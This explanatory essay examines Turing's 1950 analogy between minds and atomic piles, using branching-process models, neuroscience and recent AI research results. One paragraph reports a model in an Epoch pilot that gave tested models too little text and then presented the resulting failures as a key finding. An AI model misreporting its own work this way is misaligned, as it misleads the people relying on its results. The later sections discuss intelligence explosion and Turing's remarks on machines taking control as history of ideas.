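# Turing's atomic-pile analogy: sub-critical and super-critical minds

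## What did Turing write, and what was the comparison for?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) compared minds to atomic piles, as nuclear reactors were called in the 1940s. A disturbance from outside soon dies away in a small pile but grows in a large enough one. Turing suggested that minds differ in a similar way. An idea put into most minds leads to little, but in a few it sets off a long train of further ideas. He then asked whether anyone could make a machine that responds as those few minds do.

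Turing (1950) made the comparison in a single paragraph on page 454 of the philosophy journal *Mind*. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper in which it appears, considers whether machines can think. Turing wrote it at Manchester University, which he had joined in 1948 to plan software for one of the first computers. The paper is now among the most frequently cited works in modern philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* entry.

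Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to argue about, so he replaced it with the imitation game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, type answers to an interrogator's questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator tries to work out which is which. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part, and this version of the game is the origin of the Turing test. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes, would guess right no more than 70 per cent of the time.

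Turing defends that expectation for much of the paper. In Section 6, the longest, he answers nine objections. In Section 7, "Learning Machines", he turns to what support he could offer for his own view, and the pile appears in the second paragraph.

### Lady Lovelace's objection

Turing introduces the pile when he returns to the sixth of the nine objections to thinking machines that he considers. This objection is that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do, and so originates nothing. It comes from notes that Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wanted to discourage exaggerated ideas of what the Engine could do. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". BBC's *A Point of View* gives the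 next sentence, which Turing left out, where she says that the Engine could follow analysis but had no power of "anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

Turing was also answering a living opponent, the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had complained to the *Times* in 1946 about the phrase "electronic brain" and quoted Lovelace in a 1949 book on calculating machines. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) treats Turing's reply as part of a dispute that the two men had carried on since 1946, though the reply itself is courteous. Hartree had added that Lovelace's remark did not rule out equipment that would "think for itself", perhaps through something like a conditioned reflex, but that the machines of her day did not seem to have that property. Turing agreed and went further. He argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage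 and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other machine that works in discrete steps. If any such machine can think for itself, then in a sense Babbage's could too, although Lovelace had no evidence that would have led her to believe it.

He then answered two variants. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked in reply who can be sure that their own "original work" did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he dd his calculations of what they would do in a hurry and got them wrong. He expected a critic to say that the surprise was the human's own creative act and no credit to the machine. He thought this led back to an argument about consciousness that he had already dealt with, and he added that finding a man or a book surprising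 takes just as much of a creative act.

The last part of Turing's answer is the most relevant to the pile. He wrote that people who deny that machines can surprise us assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this assumption. It is often useful, but it is false, and it leads people to see no merit in working out consequences. If consequences have to be worked out one after another, one mind may keep drawing them long after another has stopped.

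These replies show only that the reasons for ruling out an original machine are poor, not that such a machine is possible. Turing admitted at the start of section 7 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". If he had any, he said, he would not have taken such trouble over other people's fallacies. He then promised to give what evidence he had, and began with Lovelace's objection and the pile analogy.

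### How an atomic pile works

The first atomic piles were literal piles of graphite bricks with uranium inside. Nuclear Engineering International's *Decontamination & Decommissioning* credits the name "pile" to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who led the construction of the first one in Chicago in 1942.

Neutrons, uncharged particles from the nuclei of atoms, drive the reaction in a pile. When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and, on average, more than one new neutron, each of which may split another nucleus. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235, the rare form of uranium on which the reaction mostly depends.

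Many neutrons never cause a fission. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the American government's 1945 report on the bomb project, lists four things that can happen to a neutron: it can escape from the uranium, be absorbed by the uranium without splitting it, be absorbed by an impurity, or cause a fission. The reaction keeps going only if the surplus of neutrons from fission covers the losses from the other three.

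Size matters because neutrons escape through the pile's surface, while fissions happen throughout its volume. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight, so a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons. At the critical size, the pile gains neutrons as fast as it loses them.

Physicists express this balance as one number, the multiplication factor k. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the full text of the same government report, Smyth explains it with a batch of 100 neutrons. If the fissions they cause produce 105 new neutrons, k is 1.05 and the reaction can grow, but if they produce 99, k is 0.99 and no chain reaction can sustain itself. A pile is sub-critical when k is below 1 and super-critical when k is above 1. The same number can describe anything that produces more of its own kind, such as ideas or improvements to a machine,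 with k as the average number of new items that each item directly produces.

Making a pile bigger is not always enough to sustain a reaction, however. In the autumn of 1941 Fermi reported a k of about 0.87 for his arrangement of graphite and uranium. This figure was for an imaginary pile of infinite size, from which no neutron escapes, so that arrangement could not have sustained a reaction at any size. Fermi's group needed purer materials and a better layout. Turing mentions only size in his paragraph.

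Turing's readers could have learned the basic physics from HM Treasury's *Statements Relating to the Atomic Bomb* (1945), a fourpenny pamphlet that explained chain reactions and why a system that was too small would lose its neutrons. British Movietone News' *British Progress in Atomic Energy Research* (1948) had shown cinema audiences a pile at the Harwell research station.

### The passage step by step

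Turing begins by restating Lovelace's objection as the claim that "the machine can only do what we tell it to do". This is stronger than what she wrote, and he knew it, since he points out in a footnote five pages later that her sentence does not contain the word "only".

Turing then illustrates the objection with two comparisons. Someone can "inject" an idea into a machine, which will respond for a while and then fall quiet, "like a piano string struck by a hammer". He also compares the machine to "an atomic pile of less than critical size". The injected idea corresponds to a neutron that enters the pile from outside and causes a disturbance with no lasting effect.

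In a small pile, as in a piano string, the disturbance dies away. But if the pile is made large enough, Turing writes, the disturbance will very likely "go on and on increasing until the whole pile is destroyed". A piano string falls silent however hard the hammer hits it, so if machines are like strings, Lovelace will always be right about them. But a sub-critical pile and a super-critical one can consist of the same materials and obey the same physics, and still respond to a neutron in opposite ways. So if machines are like piles, we can infer little about what a different machine would do from the fact that every machine of 1950 fell quiet. Turing gives no reason to think that machines are like piles, but he does show that the objection assumes they are like strings.

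(The destruction belongs to a pile that nobody is controlling. Smyth's report says that even in 1940 it seemed likely that materials which absorb neutrons could hold a power-producing reaction in check.)

Turing then asks whether minds and machines show anything similar. He thinks human minds do seem to. Most are sub-critical, meaning that an idea put to them provokes, on average, "less than one idea in reply", so k is below 1 if we count ideas instead of neutrons. A "smallish proportion" are super-critical, and in these one idea may lead to "a whole 'theory' consisting of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas", with each generation of ideas provoking the next. Animals' minds seem to him "very definitely sub-critical". He cites no observations for any of this. He ends the paragraph by asking "Can a machine be made to be super-critical?" and leaves the question unanswered.

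The parts of the comparison match up as follows.

| In the pile | In the mind |
|---|---|
| A neutron that enters from outside | An idea that someone presents |
| The new neutrons it produces through fission | The ideas that come in reply |
| Later generations of neutrons | "Secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas" |
| A disturbance that dies away | A response that soon stops |
| A disturbance that grows until it destroys the pile | A whole theory |
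| The size of the pile | Turing names nothing |
| The escape and absorption of neutrons | Turing names nothing |

The lack of a counterpart for "size" is the more awkward of the two gaps, since size is the one thing Turing changes to make a sub-critical pile super-critical. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) in effect fills this gap with data and computing power. Machine learning systems improve in characteristic ways once they pass certain thresholds of both, and Gonçalves credits Turing with having conjectured such "critical-scale phenomena" on this page. That reading is generous, because the threshold in Turing's paragraph concerns how many ideas one idea provokes, and he does not tie it to the scale of the equipment. On the next page he calls the problem "mainly one of programming". He guesses that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough for the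 imitation game, and that the machines of his day probably needed no extra speed.

### The onion and the disclaimer

Turing then compares the mind to an onion. When we study the mind, he writes, we find some operations that we can explain mechanically. We say that these are not the real mind, only a skin that we must strip off to reach it. Underneath we find another skin to strip off, and so on. Turing asks whether we ever reach the real mind this way or eventually come to a skin with nothing inside. If there is nothing inside, the whole mind is mechanical. This comparison addresses an objection that the atomic-pile comparison does not. Someone might accept that a machine could produce many ideas and still insist that people have some further ingredient that no mechanism could supply.

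Turing then says that the two paragraphs "do not claim to be convincing arguments" and would be better described as "recitations tending to produce belief". This seems somewhat at odds with his promise, a few lines earlier, to present his evidence. He says the only really satisfactory support will come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment.

Gonçalves takes the phrase about recitations as a sign that Turing was knowingly writing propaganda. Robin Gandy, Turing's student and friend, supports this reading. He recalled in the 1990s that the paper was meant "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda", and that Turing read parts of it aloud to him with a smile and sometimes a giggle. This seems about right for the pile and the onion, but it would be unfair to the paper as a whole, because Turing applies the disclaimer only to these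 two paragraphs and follows them with a practical proposal.

### From the pile to the child machine

Turing's proposal starts from the need for a quicker way to write a program for the imitation game. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might just finish the program, provided none of their work was thrown away.

Turing suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the first program could be fairly simple. Experimenters would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of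 a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. Rewards and punishments would do part of the teaching, but they carry very little information, so the machine would also need to take instruction in some symbolic language. Turing had already taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Here Turing returns to Lovelace's objection for the last time, now with an argument rather than a simile. He writes that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas someone who programs an ordinary computation aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Once a machine has learned things that its teacher cannot trace, he writes, it seems strange to say that it can do only what we know how to order it to do. He does not use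 the words "sub-critical" and "super-critical" again, and he never says which would describe a well-taught child machine.

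## What exactly makes a mind sub-critical or super-critical?

To tell whether a machine is super-critical, we would need a more exact version of Turing's definition of a sub-critical mind as one that gives, on average, "less than one idea in reply". The standard mathematical model for this sort of average is the branching process, which Francis Galton and Henry Watson developed in the 1870s to study how family names die out. In this model, each idea independently produces a random number of new ideas, k on average, and each new idea then does the same.

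### How far one idea goes

One idea produces k ideas on average, those produce k² between them, the next generation has k³, and so on. If k is below 1, the expected size of the whole cascade, counting the first idea, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

This comes to 2 ideas when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. So sub-critical minds can differ enormously in how many ideas they get from one.

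If k is above 1, the sum grows without limit. A particular cascade may still die, because the first few ideas may happen to produce nothing. Call the chance of this q. The cascade dies only if every idea that the first one produces starts a cascade that also dies. Each of those smaller cascades has the same chance q of dying, so if there are j of them, the chance that they all die is q to the power j. Averaging over the possible values of j gives an equation for q. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of many independent and individually unlikely events, the equation is

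q = e^(−k(1 − q)).

When k is 1 or less, the only solution is q = 1, so every cascade eventually dies. When k is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the true chance that a cascade dies.

| k | Chance that the first idea gets no reply | Average size of a cascade | Chance that a cascade never dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 100 | 0 |
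| 1.1 | 33% | no finite average | 18% |
| 1.5 | 22% | no finite average | 58% |
| 2 | 14% | no finite average | 80% |

A mind with k = 0.99 would be hard to tell from one with k = 1.1 by watching what happens to a few ideas, since both ignore about a third of them. A single long cascade is also weak evidence that a mind is super-critical, because at k = 0.9, where the average cascade has 10 ideas, a little under 2% of cascades still reach 100 or more.

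Turing's definition is ambiguous because "in reply" could cover only the direct replies to an idea, or everything that eventually follows from it. If it covers everything, the expected number of replies is k/(1 − k), which is less than one only when k is below 0.5. A mind with k = 0.7 would then not count as sub-critical, even though all its cascades die out. The comparison with the pile works only if Turing meant direct replies, and his mention of "secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas" suggests that he did.

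Turing wrote that a disturbance in a large enough pile will "very likely" keep growing, but that an idea in a super-critical mind only "may" lead to a theory. For a single neutron, "very likely" is true only if k is well above 1. At k = 1.05, the figure in Smyth's worked example, the Poisson model gives one neutron about a 9% chance of starting a lasting reaction. But stray neutrons keep arriving in a real pile, and the chance that at least one of fifty will start such a reaction is over 99%. "May" is the right word for one idea in one mind, because even at k = 1.5 about 42% of cascades die out. We should therefore expect a super-critical thinker to drop many good suggestions.

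### Why a prolific mind may still be sub-critical

People do not usually get one idea and then sit in an empty room. They read, talk to colleagues and run into problems, all of which supply ideas from outside. Suppose that s ideas arrive from outside at each step, where a step is one round of replies. The number of new ideas at each step is then k times the number at the step before, plus s. If k is below 1, this settles at the level N where N = kN + s, which gives

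N = s/(1 − k).

Someone with k = 0.9 who takes in 20 ideas per step will settle at 200 ideas per step, while someone with k = 0.98 who takes in only 2 will settle at 100. Both are sub-critical, and the first person is twice as productive even though the second is much closer to critical.

A sub-critical mind's output can also rise for a long time. With k = 0.99 and one outside idea per step, output climbs towards 100 ideas per step but reaches only about 40 after fifty steps. Anyone watching over that period would see steady growth and could mistake the mind for a super-critical one.

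If the outside supply of ideas stopped, output would halve in about 7 steps for the person with k = 0.9 and in about 34 for the person with k = 0.98. A super-critical mind that already had plenty of ideas in play would very probably keep producing more.

### What counts as an idea?

The analogy so far treats ideas as interchangeable, like neutrons, but ideas differ from one another. Imagine a program that answers any sentence with two longer ones, by putting "Some people believe that" and "Nobody can prove that" in front of it. If we feed its answers back in, it will continue with k = 2 until it runs out of storage, without ever repeating a sentence. If every new sentence counts as an idea, a machine running this program is super-critical, and the machines of 1950 could have run it, but Turing was clearly asking about more than the production of new sentences.

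We have to count only ideas that meet some standard, and k depends on that standard. Suppose that each good idea prompts three thoughts in someone, one of them good, and that the bad ones lead nowhere. Counting all three gives 3, while counting only the good one gives a k of exactly 1. With a slightly stricter standard, k would fall below 1 and the same person would count as sub-critical.

A super-critical mind with a limited subject would also fall quiet eventually, because ideas repeat and run out. Suppose that k starts at 2 and that every reply comes at random from a fixed stock of possible ideas. Once the cascade has used half the stock, half of the replies are repeats, so k has fallen to 1 and growth stops. The cascade then dwindles and ends after using about 80% of the stock. (The same equation gives the chance that a cascade never dies, which is why 80% appears twice.)

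Combining ideas can have the opposite effect. Two ideas that produce no others separately may together produce a third. A branching process leaves this out because it assumes that each idea produces its successors alone. If combination matters a lot, k will rise as the stock of ideas grows, and a mind could start sub-critical and become super-critical by learning more.

The value of k also need not be the same in every subject. Suppose that a person works in two fields, and that an idea in either one produces on average 0.5 new ideas in the same field and 0.6 in the other. This person is sub-critical in each field taken alone, but super-critical across both, where k is 1.1. So it may not make sense to call a mind sub-critical or super-critical without saying which subjects we are counting.

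To measure k for a person, we would need a rule for deciding when two ideas are the same, a standard for judging their worth, and a record of which idea prompted which. The record is the hardest to get, because people often do not know where their ideas came from. We would also have to separate out ideas that came from outside, and wait long enough to catch late replies. A machine is easier to study in some ways, because an experimenter can log everything it writes, cut off its input, and run it again from the same starting point. But the log records only the order in which ideas appeared, and someone still has to judge which are new and worth having.

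### The critical brain hypothesis

Neuroscientists have measured a multiplication factor in brains, though it counts neurons that set off other neurons. According to the critical brain hypothesis, networks of neurons tune themselves to the point where each spike (a neuron's electrical pulse) causes one further spike on average. In *25 years of criticality in neuroscience*, Wilting and Priesemann (2019) trace the hypothesis to 1994 and credit its popularity mostly to an experiment that John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz published in 2003.

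Beggs and Plenz recorded electrical activity in slices of brain tissue kept alive in a dish. The activity came in bursts called avalanches, whose sizes followed a power law. In a critical branching process, the frequency of avalanches should fall with size to the power 3/2, so an avalanche 100 times larger should be 1,000 times rarer. Other groups then found power laws in cats, monkeys and people. However, most of this evidence from living brains came from coarse signals that pool the activity of many neurons. When researchers recorded individual spikes in awake animals, they typically found no power law.

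Wilting and Priesemann give several reasons to distrust avalanche counts. A living brain is never silent for long, so avalanches overlap, and where one ends depends on how the analyst divides up time. Changing input from outside can also produce a power law in a network that is not critical. They instead estimate the factor, which they call m, from how strongly activity at one moment predicts later activity. In living animals they found m between 0.94 and 0.998. By the formula above, one spike would lead to a cascade averaging between about 17 and 500 spikes, including itself. They conclude that living cortex is slightly sub-critical, while networks grown in a dish, which receive no outside input, become critical.

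Hengen and Shew (2025), in *Is criticality a unified setpoint of brain function?*, analysed 140 datasets published between 2003 and 2024 and found support for the criticality hypothesis. They attribute the long controversy to a choice of method that has no bearing on what brains do. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since one side would call a network with m = 0.99 "near-critical" and the other would call it "sub-critical".

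Some papers in this literature cite Turing as a predecessor. *Critical brain dynamics at large scale* (Chialvo, 2013) says he was the first to speculate that the brain "needs to be at a critical regime" to work properly. But Turing's 1950 passage is about minds and ideas, and does not mention neurons. He thought most people's minds were sub-critical, and he did not suggest that a mind has to be at the critical point to work well.

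We can't infer anything about ideas from the neural results. Having one idea presumably involves a vast number of spikes, and a brain in which each spike causes 0.98 others might have many ideas or hardly any. Wilting and Priesemann found the same narrow range of m across species, brain areas and tasks. If m measured what Turing meant, it should differ between animals and people, and between most people and the few whose minds he considered super-critical. An m above 1 would not help a brain think of theories either, since Wilting and Priesemann associate it with instability.

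### Do present AI systems sustain cascades of ideas?

Language models can take their own output as input, so an experimenter could give one an idea and let it continue alone. Most of the available evidence is less direct. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model write 4,000 research ideas on a topic, showing it the titles of its earlier ideas so that it could avoid repeating them. Only about 200 were distinct. This suggests a small stock of ideas, but it doesn't measure k, because the researchers repeated the same request rather than asking what followed from each idea. The model is also more than two years old.

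Researchers still find something similar in newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that slightly older models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a simple count of ideas would have scored as a successful reply.

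*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study of two cases, reports a longer test. The researchers gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and six days to work. The original papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes. The agents could do the engineering, but they responded uncreatively when a research design turned out to be flawed, and they were poor at backing out of dead ends. Both weaknesses would keep k low, since most research ideas fail and the next idea often has to come from the failure. Two cases is a small sample, though, and the reviewers were judging whole papers, so an agent could have had a fair number of good ideas and still failed.

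Results in mathematics and theoretical computer science suggest the opposite. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the least total weight. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers checked the work, then simplified and clarified it.

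This is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only produce isolated suggestions, because an algorithm of this kind, with its proof, is a good candidate for what Turing called a whole theory. But it doesn't show that the model is super-critical. The cascade was finite, and we hear about the attempts that succeed. In a system with k = 0.9, nearly 2% of cascades exceed 100 ideas, so running it on thousands of problems should produce some long and valuable chains.

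The result is also consistent with what Epoch found about reused ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day that month. Both proofs finish with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". A model can evidently reuse old ideas and still discover something important. The two proofs also looked similar to Aaronson, so it is again unclear whether to count them as two ideas or one.

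In other recent work, people and machines both contributed to the cascade of ideas. Claude Opus 5.5 found a first algorithm and a hardness result for *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper on spanning trees, and the human authors then simplified the algorithm's construction and replaced one of its parts. For *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the authors developed the ideas behind two theorems in discussion with GPT-6 Astra. If we counted successor ideas in either case, we would be measuring k for the partnership. The machine's own k could be much lower, since the people kept supplying it with new ideas and told it which of its own to pursue.

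The effect of AI also seems to differ between subjects. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports faster discovery in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities, but no clear acceleration across seven long-running optimization problems, such as training a small language model faster or improving a chess program. Progress on these seven problems is easy to score, so the ease of checking answers doesn't seem to explain the difference by itself. A rise in the rate of discovery could also come from either a higher k or more people putting questions to the models.

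To separate the two, an experimenter would have to give a model one idea, supply nothing further, and have judges count the new and worthwhile ideas in each generation. None of these results comes from such an experiment. The six-day trials probably came closest, and their agents had trouble moving from a failed idea to a better one, a step that a cascade depends on.

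## Was Turing describing runaway intelligence?

Readers have found at least three things in the pile paragraph: an answer to Lovelace about originality, a claim that a complex enough machine becomes different in kind, and an early forecast of runaway machine intelligence. The text best supports the first reading. The evidence for the forecast comes mainly from Turing's other writings, and the mathematician John von Neumann had come closer to the idea of runaway intelligence in a lecture ten months earlier.

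### Giving back more than was put in

If a machine can do only what we order it to do, then everything it gives back was in some sense already in what we gave it. A super-critical machine would be a counterexample. At k = 1.5, one idea from outside would have about 170 descendants on average after ten generations. Only one or two would be direct replies to it, and the rest would be replies to the machine's own ideas. This explains why Turing's paragraph begins with someone "injecting" an idea and ends by asking whether a machine can be super-critical.

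However, having many ideas is not the same as having original ones. Someone who answers a hard question with a single brilliant idea has still originated something. In his May 1951 BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing described originality without referring to the number of ideas. He said that if a program led a machine to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it. He compared giving a machine its orders to planting a seed, since the plant comes up whether or not we understand germination.

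That is a more direct answer to Lovelace than the pile analogy, because it separates giving an order from knowing what will follow. The pile analogy adds an account of how a machine could keep having ideas after people stopped supplying them.

### Lucas and the threshold of complexity

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that the pile analogy was about complexity. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (1961) argues that no machine can be a complete model of a mind. He relies on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic, a formula that means, in effect, "This formula is unprovable in the system". A proof of the formula within the system would make it false, so a consistent system cannot prove it. The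 formula is therefore true, because it is unprovable in the system.

Lucas holds that every machine embodies some formal system, so for each machine there is a formula that it cannot produce but that we can see is true. Adding that formula to a second machine doesn't help, because there is another true formula that the second machine cannot produce.

Turing had discussed this sort of argument in 1950. He called such a victory a "petty triumph" over one machine, and said that no one could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas answers that he is asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. If a mind can reach even one trivial truth that a given machine can't, he argues, then the machine is not a model of that mind.

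He discusses the atomic pile near the end. In his reading, most brains and all present machines are sub-critical and respond in a "stodgy and uninteresting way", while a few brains, and perhaps some future machines, "scintillate on their own account". He thinks Turing is suggesting that this is only a matter of complexity, and that a qualitative difference appears above a certain level.

Lucas grants that this may be so. A complex enough machine might stop being predictable, even in principle, and begin to have a mind of its own. But it would then "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act". He says we must be able to understand a machine as a whole from the operation of its parts. Each part must either do what its construction and initial state determine, or choose at random from a fixed set of options. Anyone who built something that broke this condition would have created a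 mind, as parents do, but by assembling parts such as valves and relays.

Turing's paragraph describes a change in the pile's size and does not mention complexity. In the BBC talk, he distinguished between the two. He said that imitating more complicated brains would require larger computers and more complicated programs, but "we do not need to use successively more complicated" computers. A pile is also a poor example of something that is more than the sum of its parts, since it obeys the same physics above the critical size as below it. If machines are like piles, a super-critical machine is as mechanical as a sub-critical one.

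Lucas also conflates being super-critical with being unpredictable. The program that puts stock phrases in front of sentences has k = 2 if we count every new sentence, yet anyone could predict what it will write. A mechanist (someone who thinks that minds are machines) can point to the opposite case, a program that Turing describes on the page before the pile. It used only 1,000 units of storage on the Manchester computer and, given a sixteen-figure number, replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number. The program followed fixed rules and stopped after one reply, yet nobody could predict that reply from the outside.

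Lucas could reply that he wrote "even in principle", and that anyone who had the code could have worked out every answer. That is true, but it is also true of much larger programs. Each step of a digital computer follows from the one before, apart from any random choices, which Lucas allows. A more complex program is harder to predict in practice, but it still fits his definition of a machine, and so would a super-critical one. Lucas would say that such a program must still fail on its Gödel formula, so the dispute depends on whether his Gödel argument works, and the pile analogy has no bearing on that.

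The argument's weak point is that we can see the formula is true only if we know the system is consistent. Lucas admits that we have no absolute proof of this and can only examine the machine to see whether it appears consistent. That might be good enough for a short program, but if a machine were too large for anyone to follow, we would have little reason to assert its formula and would lose our advantage over it. Lucas replies that a machine that really is a model of us must be consistent if we are, and that we have to assume we are consistent in order to think at all. This assumes we can vouch for our own consistency in a way that no machine could, which is close to what he set out to prove.

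### Multiplying ideas and growing minds

Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, reads Turing as describing runaway intelligence. In *The Turing Test, 1950*, part of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, he writes that Turing envisaged that machine intelligence "could take off once it reached a 'critical mass'". He adds that the logical consequence is machines that not only match people but surpass them, and that a later article on superintelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes essentially the same argument as Turing's paper.

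In Turing's paragraph, however, it is the number of ideas that grows. A pile's size and materials determine its multiplication factor, k, which stays the same as the neutrons multiply. Similarly, Turing's super-critical mind has more and more ideas without getting any better at producing them.

In an intelligence explosion, the mind itself improves. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, used the term in 1965 for a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. Because the new machines are better designers, k can rise as the process continues. A fire is a closer comparison than a pile, because the heat it gives off sets more of the wood alight.

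To see how much this matters, suppose three minds each start with 100 ideas. The first has a constant k of 0.9 and the second a constant k of 1.1. The third starts with a k of 0.9, but some of its ideas are about how to think better, and these raise its k by 5% after each round of replies.

| Rounds of replies | New ideas per round, k stays at 0.9 | New ideas per round, k stays at 1.1 | New ideas per round, k starts at 0.9 and rises |
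|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 73 | 133 | 84 |
| 6 | 53 | 177 | 110 |
| 10 | 35 | 259 | 313 |

The third mind has a k above 1 from the fourth round onwards. It starts out sub-critical and makes itself super-critical, which the pile in Turing's paragraph cannot do, since somebody has to come along and make it bigger. (The steady 5% is only an assumption. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, k might level off before it reached 1.)

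The outcomes Turing describes also differ. The pile is destroyed, while the super-critical mind produces a "theory", and he describes no mental equivalent of the destruction. He thinks some people are already super-critical. Their intelligence has not run away, so judging by this passage alone, a super-critical machine would be comparable to an inventive person.

Hodges' sentence is defensible if it means only that a machine's output of ideas could rise sharply once it passed a threshold. The pile analogy alone does not support the further step to machines that surpass us.

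### The other ingredients in the 1950 paper

Turing's paper does contain some of what is missing. On page 449, five pages before the pile analogy, he answers the claim that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. He says a machine may help to write its own programs or predict the effects of changes to its structure. It can also observe the results of its behaviour and revise its programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". He calls these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". On the last page he hopes that machines will eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

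Combining these remarks with the pile analogy can lead to something like the third mind in the table, so it's understandable that modern readers make the connection. If some of a machine's ideas improve its own program, and a better program produces better ideas, then k will rise.

Turing himself doesn't say that a machine which has improved its program will be better at finding the next improvement. He brings up self-modification to show that a machine can be its own subject matter. When he explains how to get a better child machine, a human experimenter thinks of the changes and judges the results.

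Turing does allow a learning machine to change some of its own rules. He thought this needed explaining, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answers that those rules stay fixed, while the ones that learning changes are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The machine he describes learns within a fixed framework, and he doesn't mention it redesigning that framework. On the last page, too, he hopes only that machines will compete with people, and he moves straight on to whether they should begin with chess or with English.

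### Machines taking control

Turing went further in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes at length. He assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines are possible and asked what would follow. He thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

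This forecast is much closer to runaway intelligence than the pile is, because the machines sharpen one another's wits without help from people. It still differs from Good's version, because the machines improve by talking and do not design their successors. Turing also gives no reason to think that sharper machines would sharpen each other faster. He does not mention the pile here.

In the BBC talk, Turing asked where we would be if a machine thought more intelligently than we do. He said that even if we could keep the machines subservient, perhaps "by turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He added that the possibility of being superseded by the pig or the rat threatens us with a similar danger and humiliation.

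Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, describes Turing's response to fears of out-of-control machines as "gentle mockery", though with "a serious edge". She thinks he was following Butler in making fun of such fears and seemed almost to welcome the lesson in humility. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's writings in 2004, had earlier been more dismissive, calling the forecasts "comic-strip stuff". Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presents Turing's mention of Butler's *Erewhon* as a signal that he was being ironic.

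The BBC script supports Proudfoot up to a point. Turing raises the danger just after saying he will turn to the irrational arguments against thinking machines, which he puts down to people not liking the idea. The pig and the rat are surely a joke. But he adds that we have lived with pigs and rats for so long, without their getting much cleverer, that we no longer worry about them, whereas "this new danger is much closer". The joke therefore makes the machines look more threatening by contrast. He says the danger, if it comes at all, will almost certainly come within the next millennium. He calls it "remote but not astronomically remote", and something that can give us anxiety.

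Turing doesn't mention *Erewhon* in this broadcast, so it cannot be the signal of irony there. The Oxford University Press article combines a reference from one talk with a joke from the other. It also reports that Turing called the prospect "remote" but omits the second half of his phrase.

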